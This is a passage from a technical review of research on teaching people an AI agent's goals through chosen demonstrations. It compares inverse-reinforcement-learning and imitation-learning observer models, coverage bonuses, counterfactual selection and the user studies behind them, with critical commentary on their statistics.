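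A follow-up study compared the best model with random scenes, which are closer to what people would see if they rode in the car. Of 33 people recruited, 28 passed the attention check. They all saw the same eight scenes, as many as in the longest of the other summaries. To avoid a lucky or unlucky draw, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how well they would teach an exact observer, and used the middle one. But random scenes usually teach an exact observer very well, so the ranking may not have shown which sequences would teach real people well. The best model scored higher than the random scenes, but not significantly ($p = 0.23$), and exact inference seemed to do worse than random.

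### Seeing only one side of a choice

People did well on the strategies they had seen in the examples. They did badly when they had seen only the opposite strategy, and worse than when they had seen neither. For instance, someone who has only seen the car merge in front of another vehicle tends to think it always does, although it sometimes merges behind, depending on the gap and the speeds. An observer who had inferred the weights could work this out without having seen both.

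To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues counted the "helpful" examples for each test scene. If the summary contained any examples of the correct strategy, they counted those. Otherwise they counted the examples of the opposite strategy and made the number negative. This count correlated strongly with the scores ($r = 0.83$), but they devised it after noticing the pattern in the same data. Judging by the reported $p$-value, they probably correlated about 42 group averages, one for each of seven summaries on each of six test scenes. Averaging removes the differences between individuals, so the correlation for single answers would be lower. The idea wasn't entirely new, since Huang, Held and colleagues had argued in an earlier workshop paper, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, that coverage matters as well as a model of noisy inference.

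They then added a bonus for coverage to the objective:

$$\max_{E_1,\dots,E_n} \; P(w^* \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) + \nu \sum_c \mathbb{1}[\text{some } \xi_i \text{ follows strategy } c]$$

The sum counts how many strategies the summary includes. The factor $\nu$ is 0 as long as another example would noticeably raise the probability of the true weights $w^*$, and 1 after that. The algorithm thus teaches the weights first, then uses the observer model to pick a good example of each missing strategy.

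For a final experiment the researchers recruited 63 more people and kept 53. One group saw the best model's examples with coverage added. The other saw eight random scenes, one for each strategy and one for each of the two goals in uninformative traffic. The researchers compared the scores with those of the earlier group that saw purely random scenes:

| Summary | $p$-value against random scenes |
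|---|---|
| Best observer model | 0.23 |
| Random scenes with coverage | 0.159 |
| Best observer model with coverage | 0.049 |

Only the combination was significantly better than random. Huang and colleagues took this as evidence that both parts are useful, but the evidence is fairly weak. Correcting for three comparisons, which they acknowledge they did not do, would raise the p-value from 0.049 to about 0.15. They also report no direct test between the two summaries with coverage, which we would need to say that the observer model adds anything once people have seen every strategy. The study ran in three separate rounds, so some of the differences could come from who happened to sign up each time.

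The paper reports a marginal effect of coverage across all four groups, with $F(1,107) = 1.82$ and $p = 0.07$. But an $F$ value of 1.82 with these degrees of freedom gives $p \approx 0.18$. A $t$ value of 1.82 would give 0.07, so the researchers may have mislabelled a $t$ value as $F$. Huang repeats the figures in the 2019 thesis. If the $F$ value is right, this test gives little sign that coverage helped.

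The need for coverage suggests that people don't rely only on an inferred reward. Huang reanalysed the confidence ratings from the user studies to see which kind of reasoning predicts them best. The five approximate observers' predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.34 to 0.40. A simple model that recalls what the car did in the same kind of scene, without inferring any reward, reached 0.40. A hybrid that takes the lower of the two predictions, so that a trajectory must seem likely on both grounds, reached 0.40 to 0.61, depending on which approximate observer it included. The best hybrid accounts for about 37% of the variation in average ratings, compared with 16% for the best single model. Huang built the hybrid to explain the coverage effect and evaluated it on the data where that effect appeared, so it still needs a test on new participants.

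### When the observer model is wrong

The thesis also includes simulations in which an observer watches a summary designed for a different one. When she was half as strict as the intended observer, with $\tau$ twice as large or $\lambda$ half as large, she learned almost nothing from any of the summaries. When she was twice as strict, she learned well from nearly all the summaries designed for approximate observers. This is a problem for how Huang and colleagues set these numbers, because they searched in steps of ten and an error of a factor of two was enough to make teaching fail. The results also suggest that it is safer to design summaries for a person who needs a lot of convincing.

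Another simulation modelled observers who ignore one of the features. For example, a passenger watching a video may not notice how sharply the car brakes. If she ignores acceleration, half of the trajectories in the summaries are no longer optimal under the correct trade-off among the remaining features, which is what she should be learning. An exact observer then usually eliminates the correct answer. The approximate observers also learned much less, though the summary for hard elimination by distance in space held up slightly better than the others. That summary also worked best with real people, so Huang suggests that the participants may have overlooked acceleration.

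Observers who considered an extra feature that the car ignores learned roughly as well as before. But the measure of success was lenient, because Huang accepted any weight on the extra feature as long as the other trade-offs were correct. An observer who gives that feature weight might still make wrong predictions in a scene where it influences her judgement.

### Working from the observer's current belief

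These methods all compare a fixed list of candidate weights, which must include the true weights. Computation also grows in proportion to the list's length. (Particle filters are one way to avoid a fixed list, since they replace implausible candidates as evidence comes in.) Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein raise both objections in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, which appeared in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They let the reward vary continuously and represent the observer's belief by samples, which they redraw as she sees more demonstrations.

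Their observer knows how the environment works but not the agent's reward. She expects the agent to prefer better actions without always choosing the best one:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^R(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^R$ is the $Q$ value under the reward $R$, and a larger $\alpha$ means that the observer expects fewer mistakes. To estimate what she believes after some demonstrations, the method draws a set of plausible rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$. Ordinary Bayesian IRL is slow because it recomputes the $Q$ values for every reward it tries, so Choudhury and colleagues use ValueWalk, a 2024 algorithm that searches over the $Q$ values directly.

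The method then scores each action by how much more likely it is under the true reward $R^*$ than the observer currently expects:

$$R_E(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid s, R_i)}$$

Suppose half of the samples put the mud cost at 1 and the other half at 3, the true value. With $\alpha = 1$, a two-step detour around one mud tile has a probability of 0.73 under the true cost and 0.27 under the lower one. The observer therefore expects the detour with a probability of 0.5, and its score is $0.73/0.5 = 1.46$. Where there is no mud, both costs lead to the same prediction, so every action scores 1. Once the observer is convinced that the cost is about 3, the detour's score also drops to about 1, and the method searches for other behaviour that would still surprise her.

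Individual scores don't reflect where an action leads, so Choudhury and colleagues treat the choice of demonstrations as a planning problem. They look for the behaviour with the highest total score over a fixed number of steps. The agent can then pass through a few uninformative states to reach one where the observer can learn a lot.

However, the formula doesn't require the demonstrated actions to be typical of the agent. Suppose the agent chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while the observer expects 99% and 1%. The usual action scores 0.91 and the rare one scores 10. A planner that maximises the score would show the rare action. This might correct the observer's belief about how often the rare action occurs, but it would mislead someone who takes the demonstration as the agent's normal behaviour.

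Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the method on a small grid with three goals of different value. They report that a simulated observer inferred the goals' rewards more accurately from the method's demonstrations than from baseline ones, and that a policy based on those inferences lost less reward, but they give no figures. They haven't yet compared the method with other machine-teaching methods or tried it with people.

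## Observers who copy actions from similar states

The imitation learning (IL) observer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states, without inferring its reasons. In Huang's reanalysis of the driving study, simple recall predicted people's ratings about as well as reward inference did, which suggests that some people may reason this way.

In 2019 Lage and colleagues built what were, to their knowledge, the first summaries for an observer who copies actions from similar states. This observer model is still less common than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In 2025, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* described IRL as the typical model of the student in machine-teaching methods.

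### Why people might reason this way

One argument for the model comes from exemplar theory in psychology. On this theory, people classify a new object by comparing it with objects they remember, and need no rule that defines the category. The 2014 category experiment that Zhu cited used a standard version of it, which Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, write out in full. If the two categories are "gets the drug" (1) and "doesn't" (0), the probability that a person expects patient $x$ to get the drug is

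$$P(1 \mid x) = \frac{S_1^{\gamma}}{S_1^{\gamma}+S_0^{\gamma}}, \qquad S_y = b + \sum_{i:\,y_i=y} e^{-c\,d(x,x_i)}$$

$S_1$ is the sum of the new patient's similarities to every remembered patient who got the drug, and $S_0$ is the same sum for those who didn't. Similarity falls with the distance $d$ at a rate set by $c$, and $b$ stands for irrelevant memories. The exponent $\gamma$ reflects how much the person can retrieve from memory when she decides. If $S_1$ is twice $S_0$, the probability that she expects the drug is 67% when $\gamma$ is 1 and 97% when it is 5.

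The other argument comes from research on how people choose their own actions. People seem to have a model-based system, which works out the consequences of each option, and a model-free system, which repeats what has worked before. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the model-free system as simple to compute and the model-based system as using experience more flexibly and efficiently. An IRL observer resembles the model-based system, and an IL observer resembles the model-free one. But these systems learn from a person's own rewards, and Lage and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen when people predict someone else's actions.

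### How actions spread between states

The IL observer is a Gaussian random field (GRF). *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) introduced GRFs as a way to label a large dataset from a few labelled examples. For the IL observer, the data points are states and the labels are actions.

Every state is a node in a network, and an edge between two states has a weight $v(s,s')$ that says how similar they are. A common choice is

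$$v(s,s') = e^{-\lVert \phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert^2/\ell^2}$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features that the observer uses to compare states, which may differ from the reward features. The length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two states can be and still count as similar.

Suppose there are only two actions, coded 1 and 0. The states in the summary $T$ keep the action the agent took there. Each unseen state gets a value between 0 and 1, and the GRF picks the values that make similar states differ as little as possible, by minimising

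$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s,s'} v(s,s')\,(a_s-a_{s'})^2$$

At the minimum, the value of each unseen state is the average of all the other states' values, weighted by similarity. Since unseen states also influence each other, the observer has to solve for all of them together:

$$\hat{\pi}_U = -L_{UU}^{-1}L_{UT}\,\pi^*_T$$

$\pi^*_T$ lists the actions in the summary, and $\hat{\pi}_U$ lists the predicted values for the unseen states $U$. Each off-diagonal entry of the matrix $L$ is $-v(s,s')$, and each diagonal entry is the sum of that state's edge weights. $L_{UU}$ is the part of $L$ that connects unseen states to each other, and $L_{UT}$ is the part that connects them to the states in the summary. The observer predicts action 1 wherever the value is above 0.5. For an agent with more than two actions, Lage and colleagues treat each action in turn as 1 and all the others as 0.

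Take four patients, A, B, C and D, with readings of 10, 11, 12 and 13.5 on a single blood marker. The summary shows that A got the drug and D didn't. With $\ell = 1$, the similarity is about 0.4 between A and B, 0.4 between B and C, and 0.1 between C and D. The other similarities are at most 0.02, so we can ignore them. The equations for B and C are then

$$0.8\,\hat{\pi}_B - 0.4\,\hat{\pi}_C = 0.4, \qquad -0.4\,\hat{\pi}_B + 0.5\,\hat{\pi}_C = 0$$

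The solution is $\hat{\pi}_B = 0.83$ and $\hat{\pi}_C = 0.67$, so the observer expects both patients to get the drug. We can also read these values as probabilities. If we start at C and keep jumping at random between patients, with jumps to more similar patients being more likely, we have a 67% chance of reaching A before D.

This differs somewhat from what exemplar theory predicts. C's reading is closer to D's than to A's, so someone who compares C only with the two patients she has seen would expect no drug. In the GRF, A's treatment spreads to C through B, even though the observer has never seen B. The GRF therefore assumes that she knows which states can occur and how similar they are, and that the only thing she doesn't know is what the agent does in them. This is plausible for a grid she can see in full, but much less so for the blood results of patients she has never come across.

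### Choosing demonstrations by counting errors

Lage and colleagues build a summary for this observer using a greedy method called expected error reduction. The algorithm tries adding each remaining state, recomputes all the observer's predictions and counts the errors. It keeps the state that leaves the fewest errors, then repeats until the summary is full. The method comes from active learning, where a program chooses which examples to ask about before it knows the answers, so it averages over the possible answers. Someone who summarises an agent already knows the agent's actions and can skip the averaging.

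In symbols, the next state-action pair is

$$\langle s,a\rangle^* = \arg\min_{\langle s,a\rangle \in U}\; \sum_{\langle s',a'\rangle \in U\setminus\langle s,a\rangle} \mathbb{1}\big[a' \neq \hat{\pi}^{+}(s')\big]$$

where $\hat{\pi}^{+}$ gives the observer's predictions after she sees the new pair. Equation 6 of the paper has $=$ in place of $\neq$. As printed, the formula would minimise the number of correct predictions and choose the least helpful example each time. The surrounding text describes the sum as a loss, so this is surely a misprint.

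Suppose the program gives the drug to A and B but not to C and D. The best summary of two patients is B and C, because the observer then correctly predicts A's treatment from B's and D's from C's. The greedy method may miss this pair. After one demonstration, the observer expects the same action for everyone, so any first choice leaves two errors. If the method happens to start with A, it can no longer end up with B and C.

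A true demonstration can also make another prediction worse. If the summary already contains A and D, adding C lowers B's value from 0.83 to 0.5, so the observer can no longer predict B. With the exact IRL observer, a demonstration can only remove wrong candidates, and the 63% guarantee for greedy selection depends on this. Lage and colleagues offer no such guarantee for the IL observer.

Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015), in *Becoming the Expert*, had already used a GRF and nearly the same greedy rule to teach people to classify images such as butterflies and seabed animals. They found that the rule first picks images from crowded parts of the feature space and only later refines the boundaries between categories. This makes sense because a typical image corrects the predictions for many more images than an outlier does. Some evidence suggests that human teachers do something similar.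 Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked adults to pick one to three examples to teach a new visual category. The models that best matched their choices scored how well the set as a whole represented the category and, in some cases, how varied it was.

However, summaries of this kind may not suit real learners. In the study by Johns and colleagues, people scored 73% when the program adapted the images to their answers, 64% with a fixed sequence from the same rule, and 67% with random images. A policy summary is normally fixed too, so this result is a reason for caution, although the researchers report no direct test between the fixed and random sequences.

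Examples close to a boundary may be a particular problem for observers with limited memory. Patil and colleagues taught 600 people to sort lines into short and long, using 20 training lines each. A model with nearly unlimited memory does equally well whether the training lines are close to the boundary or far from it, as long as they are placed symmetrically. People who trained on lines close to the boundary did worse than those who trained on random lines, as the model with limited memory had predicted. The pair B and C from the drug example might cause similar trouble for someone who has to remember the patients. Memory should matter less if the summary stays on the screen, as it did in Lage and colleagues' human study.

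### Giving each observer the other's summary

Lage and colleagues then tested the effect of choosing a summary for the wrong kind of observer. They built summaries for the IL observer with the GRF and for the IRL observer with SCOT, gave both to a simulated observer of each kind, and averaged the results over 75 random restarts. Even the match between SCOT and the IRL observer was imperfect, because SCOT assumes exact inference, while the observer used maximum-entropy IRL, which allows for slightly suboptimal actions.

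They used three environments:

- **Gridworld:** a 9×9 grid of tiles in five colours, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points in random order. Summaries contained 24 states.
- **Pac-Man:** a 6×7 grid with one food pellet, walled in on three sides, and one ghost that always moves towards Pac-Man. The agent heads for the food unless this would lead to a collision. Summaries contained 12 states.
- **HIV treatment:** a simulated patient described by six biomarkers. The agent decides whether to give each of two drugs, so it has four possible actions. Summaries contained 24 states.

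The main measure was reconstruction accuracy. The researchers also measured how much total reward differs between the agent's policy and the predicted one. In almost every case, an observer did much better with the summary made for her. The table gives the accuracies for the individual summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people:

| Environment | Summary made for | IL observer's accuracy | IRL observer's accuracy |
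|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | IL | 89% | 44% |
| HIV treatment | IRL | 76% | 91% |
| Gridworld | IL | 63% | 20% |
| Gridworld | IRL | 24% | 91% |

In the gridworld, an observer with the wrong summary does little or no better than the 20% expected from guessing. In the HIV simulator, the IL observer loses only 13 points with the IRL summary, while the IRL observer loses 47 with the IL summary. These differences may be larger than usual, because the researchers picked these summaries partly because they showed a clear effect of mismatch. The HIV summaries were also kept to 12 states to fit on one page.

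The averaged results had two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the IRL observer did about as well with an IL summary as with an IRL summary. In the HIV simulator, the IL observer often predicted the wrong action after seeing an IRL summary made of four-step trajectories, but the policy she predicted earned nearly as much reward as the agent's.

### Why each model suits some environments

With matched summaries, the IRL observer was more accurate in the gridworld, and the IL observer was more accurate on average in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator. The two HIV summaries in the table are a slight exception. The gridworld is ideal for IRL because the agent's reward depends only on tile colour. Once the observer knows what each colour is worth, she can plan the best route from any tile.

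The IL observer can't plan. If she knew only a tile's colour, she would have to predict the same action on every blue tile, wherever the valuable tiles were, so Lage and colleagues also gave her the colours of the neighbouring tiles. This helps when the agent's goal is on a neighbouring tile, but not when it is four tiles away. Her accuracy kept improving as the summaries grew, up to the largest size tested, 60 of the 81 tiles, which suggests that she was partly memorising the map.

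The delivery robot example shows the same weakness. Suppose the IL observer has seen the robot take a two-step detour around one mud tile, and cross another where the detour would have been four steps. The robot now faces three mud tiles with an eight-step detour. If she compares situations by the number of mud tiles and the length of the detour, this one is closer to the case where the robot crossed, so she will wrongly predict that it crosses again.

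Pac-Man is easier for the IL observer, partly because of the features the researchers chose. They gave her the direction of the nearest food and whether a step in each direction would hit a wall or a ghost. The agent moves towards the nearest food unless it would collide with the ghost, so these features nearly determine its next move. The IRL observer instead received the distance to the food and whether Pac-Man had eaten or been eaten. The two observers therefore differ in what they see as well as in how they reason.

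In the HIV simulator, both observers used the same six biomarkers. To infer a reward, the IRL observer has to know how each treatment changes all six, which is hard to represent because the simulator's readings are continuous. The IL observer doesn't need to know this. Lage and colleagues grouped the readings into 100 clusters for the IRL observer. The grouping in itself lost little accuracy, since giving every state the most common action in its cluster is right more than 95% of the time. *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, a set of slides by Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, gives Pac-Man's reward as a combination of pellets and ghosts but shows only question marks for the HIV program's reward.

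### When one summary serves both observers

If we don't know how someone will reason, we want a summary that works either way. In a short companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) looked for such summaries in the same three environments. They averaged over 20 restarts and used summaries of 48 states in the gridworld and 24 in the other two.

In the gridworld they found none. Even with more than half of the tiles in the summary, neither observer could make good use of the other's examples. In Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, some summaries held up better than others:

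- In Pac-Man, the IL observer learned more from IRL summaries made of two-step trajectories than from those with longer ones.
- In the HIV simulator, she learned more from two- or three-step trajectories than from four-step ones.
- Also in the HIV simulator, the IRL observer learned more from an IL summary with a length scale of 10 than from one with a length scale of 1.

Shorter trajectories probably help because the examples cover a wider range of states. A budget of 24 states allows twelve two-step trajectories but only six four-step ones, and successive states in a trajectory tend to be similar, so the IL observer learns much the same thing from each. Similarly, in *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues found that people learning to classify rocks classified new ones better after broader training than after focused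 training on a small set.

The companion paper tests only whether a summary made for one observer also suits the other. A more direct approach would be to search for the summary that maximises the lower of the two observers' accuracies. In the gridworld, this would probably mean splitting the budget of examples between the observers, leaving fewer for each.

### What counts as similar

The IL observer's predictions depend heavily on the length scale. As it approaches zero, the GRF starts from the summary and repeatedly finds the unlabelled state closest to any labelled one, then copies the action across. Zhu and colleagues warn that this works well only if the groups are clearly separated. If the length scale is very large, all states look equally similar and the observer gives every unseen state the average of the actions in the summary. In the drug example, B and C would both get 0.5.

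The scale of the features matters just as much. If one biomarker varies between 0 and 1 and another between 0 and 1,000, the second will dominate any simple distance between patients, whatever its medical importance. Zhu and colleagues allow a separate length scale for each feature and suggest a way to learn these scales from the data, but they also say the right choice of network is often unclear. In their main paper, Lage and colleagues tried two kinds of similarity function and length scales of 0.1 and 1, and kept the settings with which the simulated observer did best on its own summaries. They did not fit the settings to human judgements of similarity, so the model may treat two states as nearly identical when a person sees little resemblance.

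Johns and colleagues had the same problem with images. In early trials, hand-designed features worked worse than features from a neural network trained on the correct categories, which grouped the images more smoothly. They still had to assume that distances between these features matched what their students saw as similar, and suggested estimating each student's sense of similarity during teaching. Policy summaries may need a similar estimate, because people in Lage and colleagues' human study judged similarity differently. Some compared the heights of the bars for a patient's biomarkers, while others compared the overall shape of the chart. Two patients whose readings differ by a constant amount have charts of the same shape but bars of different heights, so people could see the same summary and copy from different patients.

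## Choosing and ordering demonstrations around what the observer expects

The order of the demonstrations doesn't affect what any of the observers described so far learns. An IRL observer applies the same constraints or likelihoods whichever demonstration comes first, so she ends up with the same belief, and the IL observer works from the whole summary at once. Order probably does matter for people, because they compare what they see with what they expected. An example that makes sense after three easier ones may mean very little on its own.

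In the doctoral thesis *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) distinguishes information gain from informativeness, which an exact observer model treats as the same. Information gain is the drop in uncertainty that the model predicts, while informativeness is the drop that occurs in the person's mind, which can be much smaller if she can't work out what the demonstration implies. Lee borrows an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with help. The language app Duolingo, for instance, aims for questions that the user has an 81% chance of getting right.

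In 2021, Lee's group ordered the demonstrations in a summary by how much each would teach an observer who reasoned exactly and had no prior knowledge. In 2022, they compared each demonstration with what the observer would expect by that point in the summary.

### From less informative to more informative

In education, scaffolding means giving learners temporary support with a task that is still beyond them, for instance by simplifying it. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies this by starting with demonstrations that narrow down the reward weights only a little. It measures how much a demonstration narrows them by the area of its BEC, the set of weights that fit the demonstration. A demonstration with a large area reveals little about the weights, and the researchers assumed that it also takes little effort to understand.

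Their algorithm builds the summary as follows:

1. Run SCOT to find the few demonstrations that together convey everything about the weights, and save these for the end.
2. Compute the BEC area of every possible demonstration and sort them by it.
3. Group them into clusters of similar area, with twice as many clusters as there are places left in the summary. Draw candidates at random from every other cluster, so that successive demonstrations differ clearly in how much they reveal.
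4. From each set of candidates, keep the one that looks most like its neighbour in the sequence. If several are equally similar, keep the least cluttered.
5. Show the result in order of decreasing area, followed by the SCOT demonstrations.

With a budget of five demonstrations, two of them SCOT demonstrations, three places remain and therefore six clusters are used. The observer sees one demonstration with low information, one with medium and one with high before the final two.

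In the fourth step, which does not involve IRL, two successive maps ideally differ by a single mud tile, so that a person can see that this tile caused the detour. Mud far from the route is irrelevant, but the person might mistake it for the cause.

### Grading the test questions

To find out what people had learned, the researchers asked them to predict the agent's route on new maps. They reused the BEC area to rate the difficulty of each question. If a wide range of weights leads to the same route, an observer needs only a rough idea of the weights to predict it. On a map without mud, the observer can predict the route whatever penalty they assume for mud. On the map with three mud tiles in a row and an eight-step detour, they have to know that the penalty per tile is at least 2.67. The demonstrations that would teach an exact observer the most are therefore also the hardest to predict.

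The difficulty levels predicted people's accuracy well in the paper's two experiments, where 162 people gave the optimal route in 89% of the easy questions, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. All three pairwise differences were significant. People were also less confident on harder questions, with a rank correlation of −0.40 between difficulty and confidence.

However, the researchers counted every answer as either right or wrong. When a question has a small BEC, another route is often almost as good, so some wrong answers to hard questions may have earned only slightly less reward than the right ones.

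The measure also failed when the agent exited a game immediately, which it did if the penalties for completing the task outweighed the reward. These exits usually had a BEC covering half the sphere of possible weights, so they should have been easy to predict, but people in pilot tests found them difficult. Lee suggests that people try to work out how to complete a task without asking whether it is worth completing. The researchers manually kept exits out of the early part of the summaries, and gave the agent no option to exit in later studies.

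### Order and appearance in the 2021 study

In the first experiment in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, SCOT's demonstrations taught people no more than less informative ones did. The second tested whether scaffolding and clearer visuals would help. It used three small grid games: the delivery robot, a game with two goals of different value, and one in which each move carries a smaller penalty once the agent has picked up a skateboard. The games showed objects as plain coloured shapes so that nobody could guess that mud was bad.

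The 108 participants saw five demonstrations in each game and then answered six questions. One group saw increasingly informative demonstrations, another saw the same ones in reverse order, and a third saw only highly informative ones. Half of each group saw demonstrations chosen to be similar and simple, and the other half saw ones chosen to be dissimilar and cluttered.

The order had no visible effect. People scored 89% on easy questions and 69% on medium ones whether they saw the demonstrations in order of increasing information or in reverse. The group that saw only highly informative demonstrations scored slightly lower, at 85% and 62%, but the differences were not significant. On the hard questions this group scored 46%, compared with 34% for the group with increasing information ($p = 0.05$). So with five demonstrations, there was no sign that people need to see less informative ones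 first. Each kind of summary seemed to help most with questions that resembled it, as we would expect if people were partly copying what they had seen.

Appearance mattered more. On hard questions, people scored 45% after similar and simple demonstrations and 31% after dissimilar and cluttered ones ($p < 0.001$). Scores on the easier questions did not differ significantly. Yet people rated the similar and simple demonstrations as more puzzling and more effortful. They couldn't watch earlier demonstrations again, and two maps that differ by one mud tile are easy to mistake for the same map. If people confuse them, the agent seems to do two different things in the same place, as one participant complained.

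When Lee later analysed the three games separately, both significant differences on hard questions held only in the skateboard game. In that game, people scored 61% with only highly informative demonstrations and 39% with demonstrations that increased in informativeness. They scored 62% with visuals and 33% without.

One likely reason scaffolding failed is that a demonstration's BEC area does not depend on what the observer has already seen. The algorithm therefore counts a repeated detour as just as informative as the first showing, although even an exact observer would learn nothing new from the repeat. As a result, demonstrations shown in order of decreasing area may not become steadily more demanding for a person watching them.

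### Working out what the observer would have expected

In 2022, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method around counterfactuals, meaning the behaviour an observer would have expected instead of what the agent did. SCOT's alternatives, which start from a single changed action, sometimes fit no reward. In the paper's example, the robot in one such alternative first avoids mud and later drives through it. No mud penalty would make a robot do this, so a person is unlikely to expect it.

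In *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the paper, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) explain that this can lead the model to overestimate what a person will learn from a demonstration, if it includes alternatives that never occur to her, or to underestimate it, if it leaves out the route she expected. SCOT could also consider changes of several actions at once, but the number of alternatives would then grow exponentially.

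The new method instead asks which routes follow from the rewards that the observer might believe in:

1. Start with the region of weights that she may hold. The researchers assumed that people know at the outset that steps cost something, and nothing else.
2. Draw a sample of weights from this region. Each one is a belief she could have.
3. For every possible demonstration and every sampled belief, compute the route that an agent with those weights would take from the same starting point.
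4. Turn the difference between this route and the real one into a constraint.
5. For each demonstration, combine its constraints with what she already knows and measure the area that remains.
6. Show the demonstration that shrinks the region by the largest factor, update the region and return to step 2.

The method stops when no demonstration would shrink the region any further. The constraint in step 4 is

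$$v \cdot \big(\mu(\xi) - \mu(\xi^{w})\big) \ge 0$$

where $\xi$ is the agent's real route, $\xi^w$ is the route that the sampled belief $w$ predicts, and $\mu$ gives the feature totals along each. The inequality has to hold for any weights $v$ that the observer goes on considering.

On the map where the robot makes a two-step detour around one mud tile, an observer who believes the penalty for mud is 1 expects the direct route. The difference between that route and the detour gives her the familiar constraint that the penalty is at least 2. An observer who believes the penalty is 2.5 already expects the detour, so the difference is zero and she gets no constraint.

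In the other map, the robot crosses a mud tile because the way around is four steps longer. The table compares this demonstration with the detour by showing how much of each observer's region would remain after either one. We measure areas on the sphere of possible weights, which at the start includes weights that make mud attractive.

| What the observer believes beforehand | Left after the detour | Left after the crossing |
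|---|---|---|
| Steps cost something | 15% | 92% |
| Mud costs at least 2 | 100% | 47% |
| Mud costs between 0 and 4 | 16% | 100% |

The observer in the first row learns little from the crossing, because the robot would take the straight route under most of the weights she considers. Once she has seen the detour, she is in the second row, where the robot would go around the mud again under about half of the weights she considers. The crossing now rules those weights out. The observer in the third row already knows that the robot will cross mud to save four steps, so she expects the crossing. The method would show a newcomer the detour and then the crossing, which is also the order in the paper's example.

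The result depends on which beliefs are sampled. Only 8% of the beliefs in the newcomer's region predict a detour on the second map, so a random sample of ten would include none of them 44% of the time. The method would then treat the crossing as if it taught her nothing.

The 2022 method gives the observer more realistic alternatives, but she still compares them exactly, with no tolerance for near misses.

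The method also doesn't limit how surprising a demonstration can be. At each step it picks the one with the largest gain, which fits poorly with the idea that a demonstration should be only slightly beyond what the person can manage. Lee explains that the method measures gain as the ratio between the region's areas before and after a demonstration, because the difference understates some gains when the observer is much less sure of one feature than another. But every candidate starts from the same region, so both measures rank the candidates the same way. The choice of measure would matter only for a rule such as aiming for 70% of the largest gain, which the researchers used in one condition of their study.

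### Introducing features in groups

The 2022 method also uses a second kind of scaffolding, which limits how many features the observer has to think about at once. The delivery robot's reward has three features: steps, mud and recharging. The method first shows only how the robot trades off mud against steps, then recharging against steps, and finally all three together. It can't start with a single feature, because behaviour reveals only how much features matter relative to each other.

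To hide a feature, Lee and colleagues remove every demonstration whose constraints involve it. They start by hiding the features that appear in the fewest constraints. A feature that appears in many, such as steps, is a useful reference for comparing the others, so the observer should see it early. Within each resulting group of demonstrations, the algorithm adds demonstrations by their counterfactual gain until none would add more information, then moves to the next group. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method in this form suits only simple rewards.

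### The 2022 study

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people and excluded 4 with unusually poor scores. They compared counterfactual selection with their 2021 method, each with and without feature grouping. The study revised the delivery and skateboard games and replaced the two-goal game with one in which two kinds of tile had different costs. Participants saw seven demonstrations in the skateboard game and five in each of the others, and this time they could rewatch them. All four summaries left the same final BEC area, so an observer making exact inferences would have learned the same amount from each.

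The researchers also changed how they graded the questions' difficulty. The BEC area ignores what the observer believes, so the new measure is the overlap between the observer's beliefs and the weights that give the right answer. For example, the crossing fits 92% of a newcomer's possible weights, so by area it counts as an easy question. But someone who has seen only the detour would predict it under just 47% of the weights she still considers.

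People gave the optimal route in 86% of easy questions, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones, and their confidence again fell with difficulty. However, the researchers computed the overlap for a single imagined person who knew only whether each feature was good or bad. They used the same difficulty ratings for everyone, so the study can't show whether adapting the measure to individuals improves it. The differences between the three levels were no larger than with the old measure in 2021, although the games were slightly different.

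Counterfactual selection did not significantly change overall scores ($p = 0.49$). It raised scores on hard questions from 37% to 44% ($p = 0.048$), but lowered them on easy questions from 90% to 83% ($p = 0.002$). People also rated it as more effortful and watched the demonstrations slightly more often. In their 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues describe the change in scores as better performance on concepts from later demonstrations and worse performance on those from early ones. They suggest that the summary moved on before people had understood the basics, and they later added tests and feedback during teaching.

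The scores of the four groups make the picture more complicated:

| Summary | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 67% | 91% | 39% |
| 2021 method, features in groups | 66% | 88% | 35% |
| Counterfactual selection | 63% | 75% | 42% |
| Counterfactual selection, features in groups | 68% | 91% | 45% |

The whole loss on easy questions comes from the group that saw counterfactual demonstrations without grouped features, which did significantly worse on these questions than each of the other groups. People who saw counterfactual demonstrations with grouped features did as well on easy questions as those who saw the 2021 summaries, and had the highest average on hard ones. The researchers found no effect of grouping when they averaged over both selection methods, but within counterfactual selection it coincided with a rise from 75% to 91% on easy questions. Perhaps people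 can cope with surprising demonstrations as long as these concern one trade-off at a time.

We can't be sure of this, because the low-scoring group differed in another way. In two of the three games, the researchers showed it demonstrations with 70% of the largest gain, so that every group saw the same number of demonstrations. The differences in overall scores between the four groups were also not significant ($p = 0.12$).

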